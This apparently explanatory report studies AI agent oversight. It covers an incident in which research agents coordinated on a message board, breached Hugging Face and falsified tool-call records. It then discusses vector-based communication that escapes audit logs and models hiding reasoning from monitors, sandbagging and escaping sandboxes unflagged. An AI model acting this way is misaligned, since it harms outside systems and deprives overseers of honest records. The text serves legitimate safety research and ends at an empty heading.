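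People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff who investigated linked the activity to the same test and to a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The company had detected the problem but had not understood what it meant.

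OpenAI's first repair failed. After an outage on July 4, the company removed the agents' credentials, restricted what they could request, and rebuilt the affected service, which also erased the messages. It resumed testing on July 7, and agents set up a new message board the next day. The rebuild had cleared the stored state, but the models still tended to look for unauthorised help, and the test still contained tasks that drove them to.

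OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Investigators following up a separate alert found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. Neither company had been able to tell from its own logs alone that both were investigating the same incident.

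### What the messages and reasoning revealed

METR and Redwood Research staff could reconstruct which agents had assigned tasks to which others, and how discoveries spread, by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

The chains of thought helped to explain why. The investigators had an AI model examine 100 agents that joined the attack when it was busiest. It classified 97 as wanting information about the test's scoring program or access to it, and 89 as looking for solutions or records of other attempts, though the investigators did not check these classifications in detail. Many agents already had the answer to their task but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, which OpenAI's version did not do. A log of actions would have shown an attack on another company, but given little sign that the agents were mainly trying to satisfy a check that did not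 exist.

The reasoning also showed that many agents knew they were going beyond their task. One acknowledged this and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces part of the cause to the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also reviewed the reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of earlier runs. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them, and serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common. Training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. These findings point to repairs in the training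 data that nobody could have chosen from the July logs alone.

### What was missing from the record

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, but the record was incomplete. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate them and check its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Some activity had disappeared when the agents' computing environments reset, and some transcripts ended early. METR traced 93 of 100 randomly sampled messages to the exact actions that produced them. It estimates that its transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board, but agents also communicated elsewhere.

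Agents had deliberately misrepresented tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. The cases METR found were all small tests and easy to recognise, but it could not rule out subtler ones. A trace is therefore weaker evidence when the agents can alter the software that records it, and an operator should keep a copy that the agents cannot access.

METR's conclusions changed as it received more evidence. It began with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285, which turned out to contain roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It learned that agents had successfully falsified some tool calls only after it received the larger set. Until then, it had also been unsure whether each name on the message board belonged to one agent.

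Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so nobody could read everything. METR spent about $400,000 worth of computing credits on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These analysis agents overlooked a large amount of data in one early draft and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. One described a deceptive action without making clear that it was malicious. METR did not catch the model lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed. The investigators also had no access to the main research model, so they had to infer causes from records instead of testing them by replay.

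### What OpenAI changed

Before the incident, OpenAI already monitored the reasoning in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. It now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Serious alerts go directly to researchers and security engineers, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Clearer rules also specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which addresses the decision that went wrong in June.

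OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the company had improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar incident.

OpenAI withdrew the research model, locked away its weights and isolated test environments more strictly. It is expanding training that rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and it is building exercises that teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

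Running models with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products was an easy repair with a surprisingly large effect. In a new evaluation based on the same test, it made models less likely to compromise outside systems, in some cases by a factor of at least 100. The result is preliminary and covers cases close to the original failure. It also depends on those protections, which were absent from the July tests.

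METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose in training, whether the planned repairs would work, and whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. On the last question, however, The Decoder reports that a May 2026 METR study of four companies had documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. The outside investigation supports much of OpenAI's account of what the agents did, but it did not test the repairs.

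## What is lost when agents exchange vectors instead of text

METR and Redwood Research could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face because the agents had posted their messages as text. If the agents had sent each other vectors, the same log would have held 70,000 blocks of numbers. Exchanging vectors, which researchers call latent communication, already works in experiments with open-weight models and is sometimes faster and more accurate than text.

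### How agents pass vectors to each other

A language model turns each input token into an embedding, a vector of numbers that it looks up in a table. Each layer then computes a new vector for that token, called a hidden state. The model uses the last layer's hidden state to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then picks one. An agent that receives text gets only the tokens the sender picked and has to process them from the beginning. In latent communication, the sender transmits vectors instead of text. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of 18 methods, finds that most transmit embeddings, hidden states or key-value caches.

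Embeddings are the simplest carrier. Suppose agent 3 is choosing its next word and gives "approved" a probability of 60% and "built" 40%. In text, it might write "approved". An early method called CIPHER would instead send the average of the two embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

0.6 × embedding("approved") + 0.4 × embedding("built")

The receiver then gets the sender's uncertainty as well as its first choice.

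Hidden states also reflect the computation that led to the choice of words. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), the sender collects its last layer's hidden states while it generates a message. A small trained network rescales them, and the receiver receives them between two marker tokens, in place of the message's words.

A key-value cache is a model's stored working memory of a text. In every layer, the model computes a key and a value for each token. It compares later tokens with the keys to decide how much of each value to use, and it stores both to avoid computing them again. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced LatentMAS, which passes whole caches between agents. In the ministry's system, it would work like this:

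1. Agent 3 processes its instructions and the planning document, which fills its cache.
2. Instead of picking a word, the software takes the last hidden state, multiplies it by a fixed matrix so that it resembles an ordinary embedding, and feeds it back in as the next input. It repeats this step, and 40 to 80 repetitions worked best in tests.
3. The software copies the keys and values from every layer.
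4. It places them in front of agent 8's own cache, layer by layer.
5. Agent 8 continues as if it had processed agent 3's context itself, and writes the report. No other agent writes anything.

Both agents must run on the same model, because a different model's layers would not match. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction by training a network to translate one model's cache into another's. All these methods need access to the models' internals, so an operator that rents a hosted model could not use them without the developer's help.

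### The case for vectors

Advocates of exchanging vectors argue that text discards information the receiver could use, and the ministry's error is a good example. Agent 3 left the words "1 GW in operation" out of its message. Its cache would have held the keys and values for those words, and agent 8 might have used them to get the right total.

Across nine benchmarks, LatentMAS was on average 2.8% more accurate than the same team using text when the agents worked in a chain, and 4.6% more accurate when specialists reported to a summariser. Results in the chain ranged from 1.6 percentage points less accurate than text to 5.4 points more accurate. LatentMAS was also about four times as fast and produced 71% to 84% fewer tokens.

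Fu and colleagues report that exchanging caches scored 3.1 to 5.4 points higher on average than exchanging text, depending on the sender, and was 2.5 times as fast. In one comparison, the text exchange took 1,596 milliseconds, including 1,312 for the sender to write 80 tokens. The cache exchange took 445 milliseconds, including 90 to translate the cache. The receiver in these tests had only 0.6 billion parameters, and the largest model in the LatentMAS tests had 14 billion, so it isn't clear how much a leading model would gain. Fu and colleagues also found cases in which a sender's mistaken understanding misled the receiver, as a wrong sentence might have.

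Liu points out that sending vectors saves time only if it is faster than writing and rereading the text. For Qwen3-8B, the cache takes up about 147 kilobytes per token. A 16,000-token context would fill 2.4 gigabytes and take about two seconds to cross a 10-gigabit network. The same context stored as text would be about 64 kilobytes.

### What a vector has room for

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000). A vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can carry at most 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much, though several things keep the real amount lower.

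The sender computes the vector from its context, so by the data-processing inequality the vector can't contain more information than the context. A context of 2,000 tokens from the same vocabulary holds at most about 33,000 bits, so a vector computed from it uses at most about half its capacity. The same 33,000-bit limit applies to the entire cache, however large it is. Real documents contain far less information, because most words are partly predictable from the ones before.

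The receiver also has to be able to use the differences between vectors. Zou and colleagues prove that matching one Qwen3-8B vector could take 377 tokens of text, assuming that a hidden state combines 4,096 independent concepts, each present, absent or reversed. Counting every combination gives about 6,500 bits, a tenth of the ceiling. That figure still includes every possible message, though a sender may never produce most of them and a receiver may respond to many of them in the same way.

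Experiments with smaller messages suggest that much of a cache is unnecessary for common tasks. *KVMARK* (2026) describes a method that keeps only 10% to 20% of the cache's positions, and *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) introduces one that transmits a single layer. The comparison with one token also somewhat understates what text can convey, since a sender can write as many tokens as it needs.

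### What disappears with the text

Text messages also serve as an audit log, as Liu notes. An operator could save every cache instead, but the caches would take up tens of thousands of times the space, and nobody could read them. In the terms used earlier, the hand-off would still be transparent but no longer legible.

Staff would also lose a way to run experiments. If agent 3 sends text, they can test whether its message misled agent 8 by changing it to "Region 2 has 6 GW approved and 1 GW in operation" and re-running agent 8 with everything else unchanged. They can also replay a stored cache exactly, but they don't know which of its numbers to change. Beyond the first layer, each token's keys and values reflect the tokens before it, so the meaning of a phrase spreads to later positions. Staff could edit the planning document and have agent 3 process it again, but this might change everything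 agent 3 computed afterwards, so it would test the effect of the document rather than one statement in the message.

When agents exchange text, people can dispute their claims directly. An official who reads that region 2 has 6 gigawatts of storage can answer that it has 1 and point to the statistics. If the agents exchange a cache instead, someone must first work out what it conveys, and the operator can then reply that the decoding is wrong.

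All of this applies to memories stored as vectors. Liu describes a system called Agent Memory that saves each agent's cache to disk in compressed form. After a restart, an agent can begin its answer up to 136 times sooner than if it reprocessed the text. But an engineer can't search such a memory for "6 GW", the way the ministry's engineer searched text when repairing the fault. In AI Village, people could at least open the misleading file and see that it was empty. Liu warns that outdated or tampered vectors can affect later work "without a readable trace". A stored cache also fits only the model that produced it, so an update to the model can make it useless. The operator can avoid most of these problems by keeping the source text of every stored cache. It can then correct the text, delete the caches computed from it, and compute new ones.

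### The July 2026 audit

If a team does better with latent messages than without them, it may seem obvious that the messages carry useful information. A causal audit in July 2026 tested this. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, intercepted LatentMAS's messages just before they reached the agent that gives the final answer. They compared the right message with no message, with messages the sender had produced for other questions in the same test, and with a message the receiver had generated for itself using the same amount of computation. The audit has five metrics:

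| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Positive signalling | Whether the message reveals a fact about the sender, here whether the sender's own answer was correct |
| Positive listening | How much the receiver's predictions change when it gets the right message instead of none |
| Causal influence of communication | How much its predictions change when it gets the right message instead of another question's |
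| Content-attributable gain | How much more accurate it is with the right message than with another question's |
| Self-substitution gap | How much more accurate it is with the sender's message than with its own |

The next table gives the effects on accuracy in percentage points. The last two columns add up to the total effect.

| Test | Model | Total effect of the right message | Effect of another question's message | Content-attributable gain |
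|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | Qwen3-4B | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | Qwen3-4B | −0.6 | −3.0 | +2.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | −1.6 | +1.6 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | Qwen3-4B | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |

On MATH-500, messages raised the larger model's accuracy by 10 points, but messages about a different problem still raised it by 8. Most of the gain therefore can't have come from the sender's work on the problem. Zhang and Emu suggest extra computation and reused context as other possible sources. On GSM8K, messages had almost no total effect on the smaller model's accuracy, because receiving a message lowered it and the right content made up for most of that loss.

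The value of a separate sender varied too. On GSM8K, the smaller model scored no higher with the sender's message than with its own. On MATH-500, the larger model scored 10 points higher with the sender's message, though the 95% interval runs from 2.5 to 20. The larger model's first-word predictions changed much less when Zhang and Emu swapped the message than when they removed it.

The audit used only 40 to 100 questions per test, so most of these estimates are rough. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) ran a larger version in August, in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B scored only 1.5 points higher with the right question's cache than with another question's, and Qwen3-8B scored no higher. In all seven comparisons with Qwen3 models on standard tests, the advantage of the right cache was smaller than the 2.8% advantage over text that Zou and colleagues had reported.

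Cheng and colleagues then gave the sender facts that the receiver needed and could not guess. The sender saw four pairings of made-up names and words, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. With the right cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 1,500 questions correctly. With a cache that didn't contain the answer, it scored 23% to 25%, about the same as guessing. When it got another question's cache, it gave that question's answer about 64% of the time, so the receiver was using what it was sent. Other channels did much worse. KVComm, which passes on a selection of layers, gave an advantage of about 9 points over a swapped cache, and Cache-to-Cache gave no detectable advantage.

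A perfect score on a choice among four proves that at least 2 bits got through per question. That is far below the channel's nominal capacity, but much more may get through, so these results don't measure the channel's total content. They do show that the carrier's size is a poor guide to what the receiver learns, and that standard tests can't show how much it learned from the channel when it could have answered the question alone. In the ministry's system, agent 8 has not seen the planning documents and depends on the other agents for its figures. A full cache carries real content in this case, and people most need to read it here.

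### Checking a text against a vector

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, trained a small "reader" model to answer factual questions about a cache. The sender passes on the cache along with a public statement. The reader breaks the statement into 16 questions, answers them from the cache, and raises an alarm if its answers disagree with the statement. In tests with invented facts, it detected 93.1% of substituted messages, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

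Because Wang and colleagues had planted the facts, they could check the reader's answers, and 99.5% were correct. A version that saw only the questions got 50%, so the reader was not guessing from the wording. Changing one fact also shifted the receiver's probability of giving the corresponding answer by 13.8 percentage points, so the receiver was using that information. Anyone who decodes real messages needs similar checks, since text descriptions of activations within one model sometimes include invented details. But the reader covers only the facts it is asked about, and it works from a compressed copy of the cache. Wang and colleagues also found that messages altered to pass the check often did, so the reader is better suited to finding mistakes than to stopping an adversary.

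Another option is to require agents to write text alongside their vectors. LatentMAS has a "debug mode" in which each agent passes on its vectors as usual and also writes a text response from the same context. In one example problem, a doll costs as much as three action figures, but the agents' answer also included the price of a toy car. Zou and colleagues traced the error to the third agent's text, though the second agent's text already contained it.

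Zou and colleagues also checked 100 maths problems by hand. The text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases where the final answer was right, and contained an error in 18 of the 20 where it was wrong. They conclude that the text is a reliable probe. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model tends to get easy problems right and hard ones wrong whether it uses text or vectors. The two could therefore agree even if the text omits something that the vectors convey. The agent also writes the text separately, so tampering with the vectors it sends would not change the text. A stricter test would use facts that only the sender has, and give one copy of the receiver the text and another the vectors. If their answers differ, the text is missing something that matters. Writing a text copy also loses much of the speed gained by sending vectors, although an operator could require one for only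 a sample of hand-offs.

Probing the channel takes less computation but answers a narrower question. Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, monitored agents' hidden channels in simulated auctions and detected collusion almost perfectly when the agents ran on the same model, but less well when they ran on different ones. A probe produces no text to compare with the vector, so people can check its results only on labelled cases. As with the earlier collusion probes, it may have learned to detect the instruction to collude instead of the decision to do so.

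An auditor with the model's weights and the sender's full input can also recompute a LatentMAS message and compare it with the one in the log, allowing for small differences between machines. This would show whether anyone had altered the message, but not what it means.

Liu recommends combining text with vectors wherever people need to audit the exchange, and *HyLaT* (2026) presents a system that does this. A digital signature can prove that a text and a vector were sent together, but their meanings may differ. The ministry's agents could keep sending each figure, status and source as text, and use vectors for the rest. To test whether the text determines the total, the engineer could keep the text fixed, swap in the vectors from another run, and see whether the total changes.

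## Why written reasoning is revealing less, and what may restore it

If the ministry's agents keep exchanging text, its staff can still read what agent 3 sent, but they may learn less about why it was sent. Newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning, and the reasoning they do write is less likely to reveal misbehaviour. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than expected by the UK AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before their release.

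There are four possible causes:

- Models can solve harder problems without writing anything down.
- Models have more control over what they write.
- Training that penalises suspicious reasoning removes the evidence and leaves much of the behaviour.
- Some new designs do more computation for each written word.

A developer can choose not to penalise reasoning and can avoid designs that hide it, but the first cause is harder to avoid because the progress behind it also makes models more useful.

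### Harder problems without written steps

Researchers test how hard a problem a model can solve without writing out a chain of thought. They measure difficulty by the time a skilled person would need, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the time horizon without written reasoning had doubled roughly every year.

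GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is far above that trend. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings, without writing out steps Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. At one doubling a year, that increase would have taken nearly three years.

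*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate estimate based on a wider range of tasks, puts the figure between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, leaving few hard enough to show where it fails. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028. Astra improved most on tasks with several dependent steps, such as looking up an entry that points to another entry, which points to a third.

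The maths figure could be too high. In September, the institute first estimated 30 minutes for Astra and warned that the model might have seen some of the problems during training. But the wider set of tasks gave a similar result, so having seen the maths problems probably doesn't explain the whole jump.

For the ministry, this weakens the argument that a model has to leave a written record when it does hard work. To total a long list of projects, an older model would have had to write down its unit conversions and running total, but a model like Astra might produce the total in one pass and write only "6 GW".

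Much of this ability seems to come from better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure prediction by perplexity:

perplexity = 2^(−(1/N) Σ log₂ pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, finds that models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation.

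A plausible reason that written reasoning is revealing less is that people leave out steps when they write. To predict the last line of a terse calculation, a model has to do the missing steps internally, so training it to predict text well also trains it to reason without writing the steps down. Lower perplexity is the main goal of pretraining, and few developers would accept higher perplexity to keep their models' reasoning in writing.

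### Control over the text

A model that reasons in writing may still be able to choose what the text reveals, but in March 2026 this ability looked weak. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid a word that the problem naturally calls for. The leading models obeyed between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it.

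The weakness was specific to reasoning. The researchers' summary, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions in 61.9% of its final outputs but only 2.7% of its chains of thought. Larger models had more control, and models that had been told someone was monitoring them had slightly more. Longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced control. In one small model trained on maths, control fell more than tenfold during training.

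OpenAI concluded that control was unlikely to be a major risk for now. It admitted that it didn't know why control was low or whether it would stay low, and promised to report the measurement for future models as an early warning.

Six months later the measurement had changed a great deal. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company compares chains of thought of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens:

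| Model | Share of reasoning texts that obeyed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Comparing texts of similar length matters because control is harder to maintain over a long text. If Astra had a 61% chance of getting through each 1,000 tokens without a slip, its chance of getting through 10,000 tokens would be 0.61¹⁰, or less than 1%. Real slips are probably not this regular. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra had detailed guidance and kept its reasoning clean up to about 10,000 tokens, after which its success fell quickly. The institute also found in December that recent models are better at leaving out specified content but struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

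Astra also tends to write less than its predecessors. This makes it harder to monitor, because there is less text to read and models control short texts best.

These tests measure only whether models follow explicit instructions about their reasoning, such as writing it in lowercase, which is very different from hiding a motive. The institute gives no figures for how often models shape their reasoning without being asked. A model would need control over its written reasoning to conceal something there, so a low score is reassuring, but a high score doesn't show whether the model would ever use that control for concealment.

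It is unclear what caused the rise. In November, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase control. This is hard to reconcile with the March finding that reinforcement learning reduces control, unless the effect depends on the model or on what the training rewards. The tenfold fall reported in March was measured in one small model trained on maths, and general-purpose agents are trained quite differently.

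### Penalising suspicious reasoning

A monitor that can spot a model planning to cheat can also be used to punish the model for such plans during training. Baker and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in 2025. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks in which it could cheat, for example by making a program exit before the tests had run. A second model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and caught far more cheating than when it saw only the actions. The researchers then made GPT-4o's verdict part of the reward, so the first model lost points whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat.

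The penalty stopped some of the cheating. But under strong enough pressure, the model kept cheating in many tasks and stopped mentioning it, so the monitor missed most of the remaining cheating.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model earns 0.3 points on average for an honest attempt and 1 point for cheating. A monitor subtracts a point when it flags the model's reasoning, which it does for 90% of cheating that the reasoning mentions and 10% of cheating that it leaves out.

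| What the model does | Task reward | Average penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

At first the model has found only two options, working honestly and cheating openly, and the penalty pushes it towards honesty. Once it finds a way to cheat without revealing it in its written reasoning, training reinforces that instead. A developer who watched only the monitor's alarms would see them fall in both phases and could easily think the problem was solved.

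Most leading developers know this result, and OpenAI has a policy of not grading chains of thought in reinforcement learning. Despite this policy, OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It expects that enough pressure of this kind would reduce monitorability.

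The pressure can also be indirect. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that training a model's answers to look good may also change its reasoning, since the same weights produce both. A developer could therefore follow the policy and still teach a model to write reasoning that sounds innocent.

### More computation per written word

Hard tasks push an ordinary transformer to write because each token gets a fixed number of layers. Recurrent depth relaxes this limit. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs its activations through the same block of layers several times before it produces the next token:

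h₁ = F(h₀), h₂ = F(h₁), …, h_r = F(h_{r−1})

Here F is the block, h is the activation and r is the number of passes. If an 80-layer model runs 20 of its layers four times, each token gets 60 + 4 × 20 = 140 layers of sequential computation without adding any weights. Results that a standard model would have to write down and read back can stay in the activations through another pass.

Developers have good reason to want this, because the model becomes more capable for its size and may need fewer tokens to reach an answer. But a monitor that reads text can read only the output of the last pass. Taken far enough, the method would put most of the reasoning inside the network, much as latent communication does with messages between agents. OpenAI found in November that some architecture changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought.

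Astra uses recurrent depth, though only a little, according to OpenAI. It still writes chains of thought that monitors can use, so some people went too far when they concluded from the news in September that it had stopped reasoning in language.

### What made Astra harder to monitor?

OpenAI says in the overview of the system card that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the institute agrees in its independent review. The Stack quotes the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who wrote that Astra solves "significantly harder problems without showing its reasoning". Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to track how well their models can be monitored, and that he has warned against a race into unmonitorability.

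People disagree about the cause. OpenAI's researchers attribute the drop to a jump in intelligence, not to pressure on the reasoning or the new architecture. Two pieces of evidence support them. Silent reasoning improves with perplexity across many models, including ones without loops. The decline also isn't confined to OpenAI. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions.

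Critics think the drop is too large to be explained by greater ability alone. Extending the earlier trend, even with generous allowance for Astra's general ability, gives a silent time horizon of well under 10 minutes. Monitorability also fell most in tests where the reasoning could be held against the model, such as those involving destructive actions, and hardly at all in some tests where the model had nothing to hide, whereas greater ability alone should make a model terser everywhere. Besides recurrent depth, critics suspect the training data, which now contains a lot of writing about how AI companies monitor chains of thought, so a model could learn from it that its own reasoning is monitored.

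The November study gives both sides something. It ties silent reasoning to perplexity, as OpenAI's explanation requires, but it also finds effects from architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data. And the two explanations overlap, because reinforcement learning and model-generated data are among the ways developers make models more capable. The useful question is how much of the loss a developer could have avoided while building an equally capable model. These experiments would help to answer it:

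| Experiment | Result if the loss comes with capability | Result if it comes from design or training |
|---|---|---|
| Plot silent time horizon against perplexity for many models | Astra lies on the line through earlier models | Astra lies well above the line |
| Train two models that differ only in recurrent depth, and compare them at equal perplexity | They solve equally hard problems silently | The looped model solves harder ones |
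| Measure control over reasoning at many points during training | It rises steadily with general ability | It jumps after a particular stage or dataset |
| Train a model with and without documents about monitoring | Its control is the same | Its control is lower without them |

Freshly written maths problems would also show how much contamination inflated the 40 minutes. draganover urges every leading developer to publish the comparison with perplexity, as OpenAI has done. The other experiments require access to training runs, which outsiders don't have. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, therefore proposes that companies give outside experts the unredacted results of such tests. The experts would check the companies' claims, run their own experiments on different architectures and training methods, and publish their findings, redacting only to protect trade secrets.

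The cause matters to an operator mainly because it helps predict how readable future models' reasoning will be. If the cause is capability, every better model's reasoning will be harder to read, whoever makes it. If it is recurrent depth or the training data, some developers could make models with more readable reasoning than others, and a buyer could reward them.

### What monitors that see actions still catch

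OpenAI tested Astra with monitors that read its reasoning, its actions or both. Astra sometimes evaded those that read only its reasoning. When it knew about the monitor and was doing something it should not, it shortened its reasoning more than usual. Monitors that read both reasoning and actions still worked reliably in practice, according to Tomek Korbak, who worked on the tests at OpenAI.

Most serious harm requires an action, such as deleting a file or contacting an outside server, and a monitor can see the action even if the model never wrote about it. Deliberate underperformance is the main exception, because the visible action is just a wrong answer. Astra underperformed without detection when instructed to do so in secret. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks when told to try. These tests don't measure how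 often the model would do either without being told to.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. In one test, the model had to solve extra maths problems without a monitor noticing. It solved them, but a monitor that saw everything and knew to look for irrelevant maths caught it every time. OpenAI infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

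That inference is somewhat too optimistic. An agent trying to inflate the ministry's total could write out its unit conversions and regional sums and leave out only its decision to count approved projects. The maths test doesn't cover this case, because the forbidden work in that test was the part that needed to be written out.

Monitors that see only actions are also becoming less effective. The institute asked models to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the least protected setup, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of the episodes, so it escaped without an alarm in about 16% of all episodes. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes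 that required the most complicated actions, which suggests that protections work best when they force a misbehaving agent to take complicated actions.

Models also change their behaviour when they think someone is watching. In 96% of episodes in one test before release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This makes good results harder to interpret, including those for alignment. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 90. If Astra received 45 flags, it might have misbehaved 50 times and been caught at the same rate, or misbehaved 100 times and been caught at half the rate. Monitors that see everything perform reliably, which favours the first explanation, but the number of flags isn't enough to tell which is right.

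These are reasons for the ministry to keep the tool calls and source documents, which would reveal agent 3's error even if the agent wrote no reasoning.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Asking a model to be more open doesn't seem to be enough. When OpenAI prompted Astra to be easier to monitor, a monitor of its reasoning caught no more hacking than with the ordinary prompt, though it caught more than when OpenAI prompted Astra to be harder to monitor.

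Anwar and colleagues propose changing the training instead. Their bound on what a monitor can gain shows that the reasoning has to contain information about the output before any monitor can profit from it, so they reward the model for putting it there. For a prompt x, a chain of thought c and an output y, the information is the average over many runs of

log₂ p(y | x, c) − log₂ p(y | x)

The first term measures how likely the model's output is given the reasoning it wrote, and the second measures how likely the same output is given only the prompt, averaged over all the reasoning the model might have written. The difference is large when the reasoning made a previously uncertain output predictable, and zero when any other reasoning would have made the output equally likely.

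The model itself supplies the first term, because it computes a probability for every token it writes. The second has to be estimated. One way is to take several attempts at the same prompt and average the probability of this output over all their chains of thought. Suppose agent 3 makes eight attempts at region 2. In four, it reasons that approved projects count, and then gives "6 GW" a probability of 98%. In the other four it reasons that they don't, and gives "6 GW" a probability of 2%. The average is 50%, so reasoning of the first kind earns

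log₂ 0.98 − log₂ 0.50 ≈ 0.97 bits

If all eight chains of thought had been filler that left the probability at 50%, each would have scored zero. An estimate from eight runs cannot exceed log₂ 8, or 3 bits, because the average includes the run being scored.

Unlike Baker and colleagues' penalty, the reward does not depend on anyone judging the content, so it needs no monitor and no labels for good and bad behaviour. A model that intends to cheat is rewarded for saying so in its reasoning if the statement helps to predict what it does next, and it has no outside reader to fool.

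In February 2026, Anwar and colleagues tested this reward alongside a more direct one, given when a monitor reading the model's reasoning judged the output correctly. The direct reward requires researchers to know the right judgement for every training example, which they seldom do outside an experiment. Both rewards significantly improved the monitor's accuracy and kept the reasoning from degenerating when the model was also under pressure to look innocent. Baker and colleagues' model had learned to hide its intentions under that pressure.

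The October paper examines whether the method can repair reasoning that has already deteriorated. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, summarise experiments on three models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. They had trained one to compress its reasoning, one to get past a monitor, and one on synthetic documents. An extra stage of training with the information reward made all three easier to monitor. In models that had not been made harder to monitor, the training helped both reasoning monitors and probes predict unsafe responses, and the reasoning had more influence on the final answer.

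This is the most promising result so far on making written reasoning more revealing again. But the three kinds of damage were known and deliberate, and nobody has established what reduced Astra's monitorability. A model that reveals less because it no longer needs to write out its reasoning may respond differently from one that was trained to write less.

### Could the reward spoil the signal?

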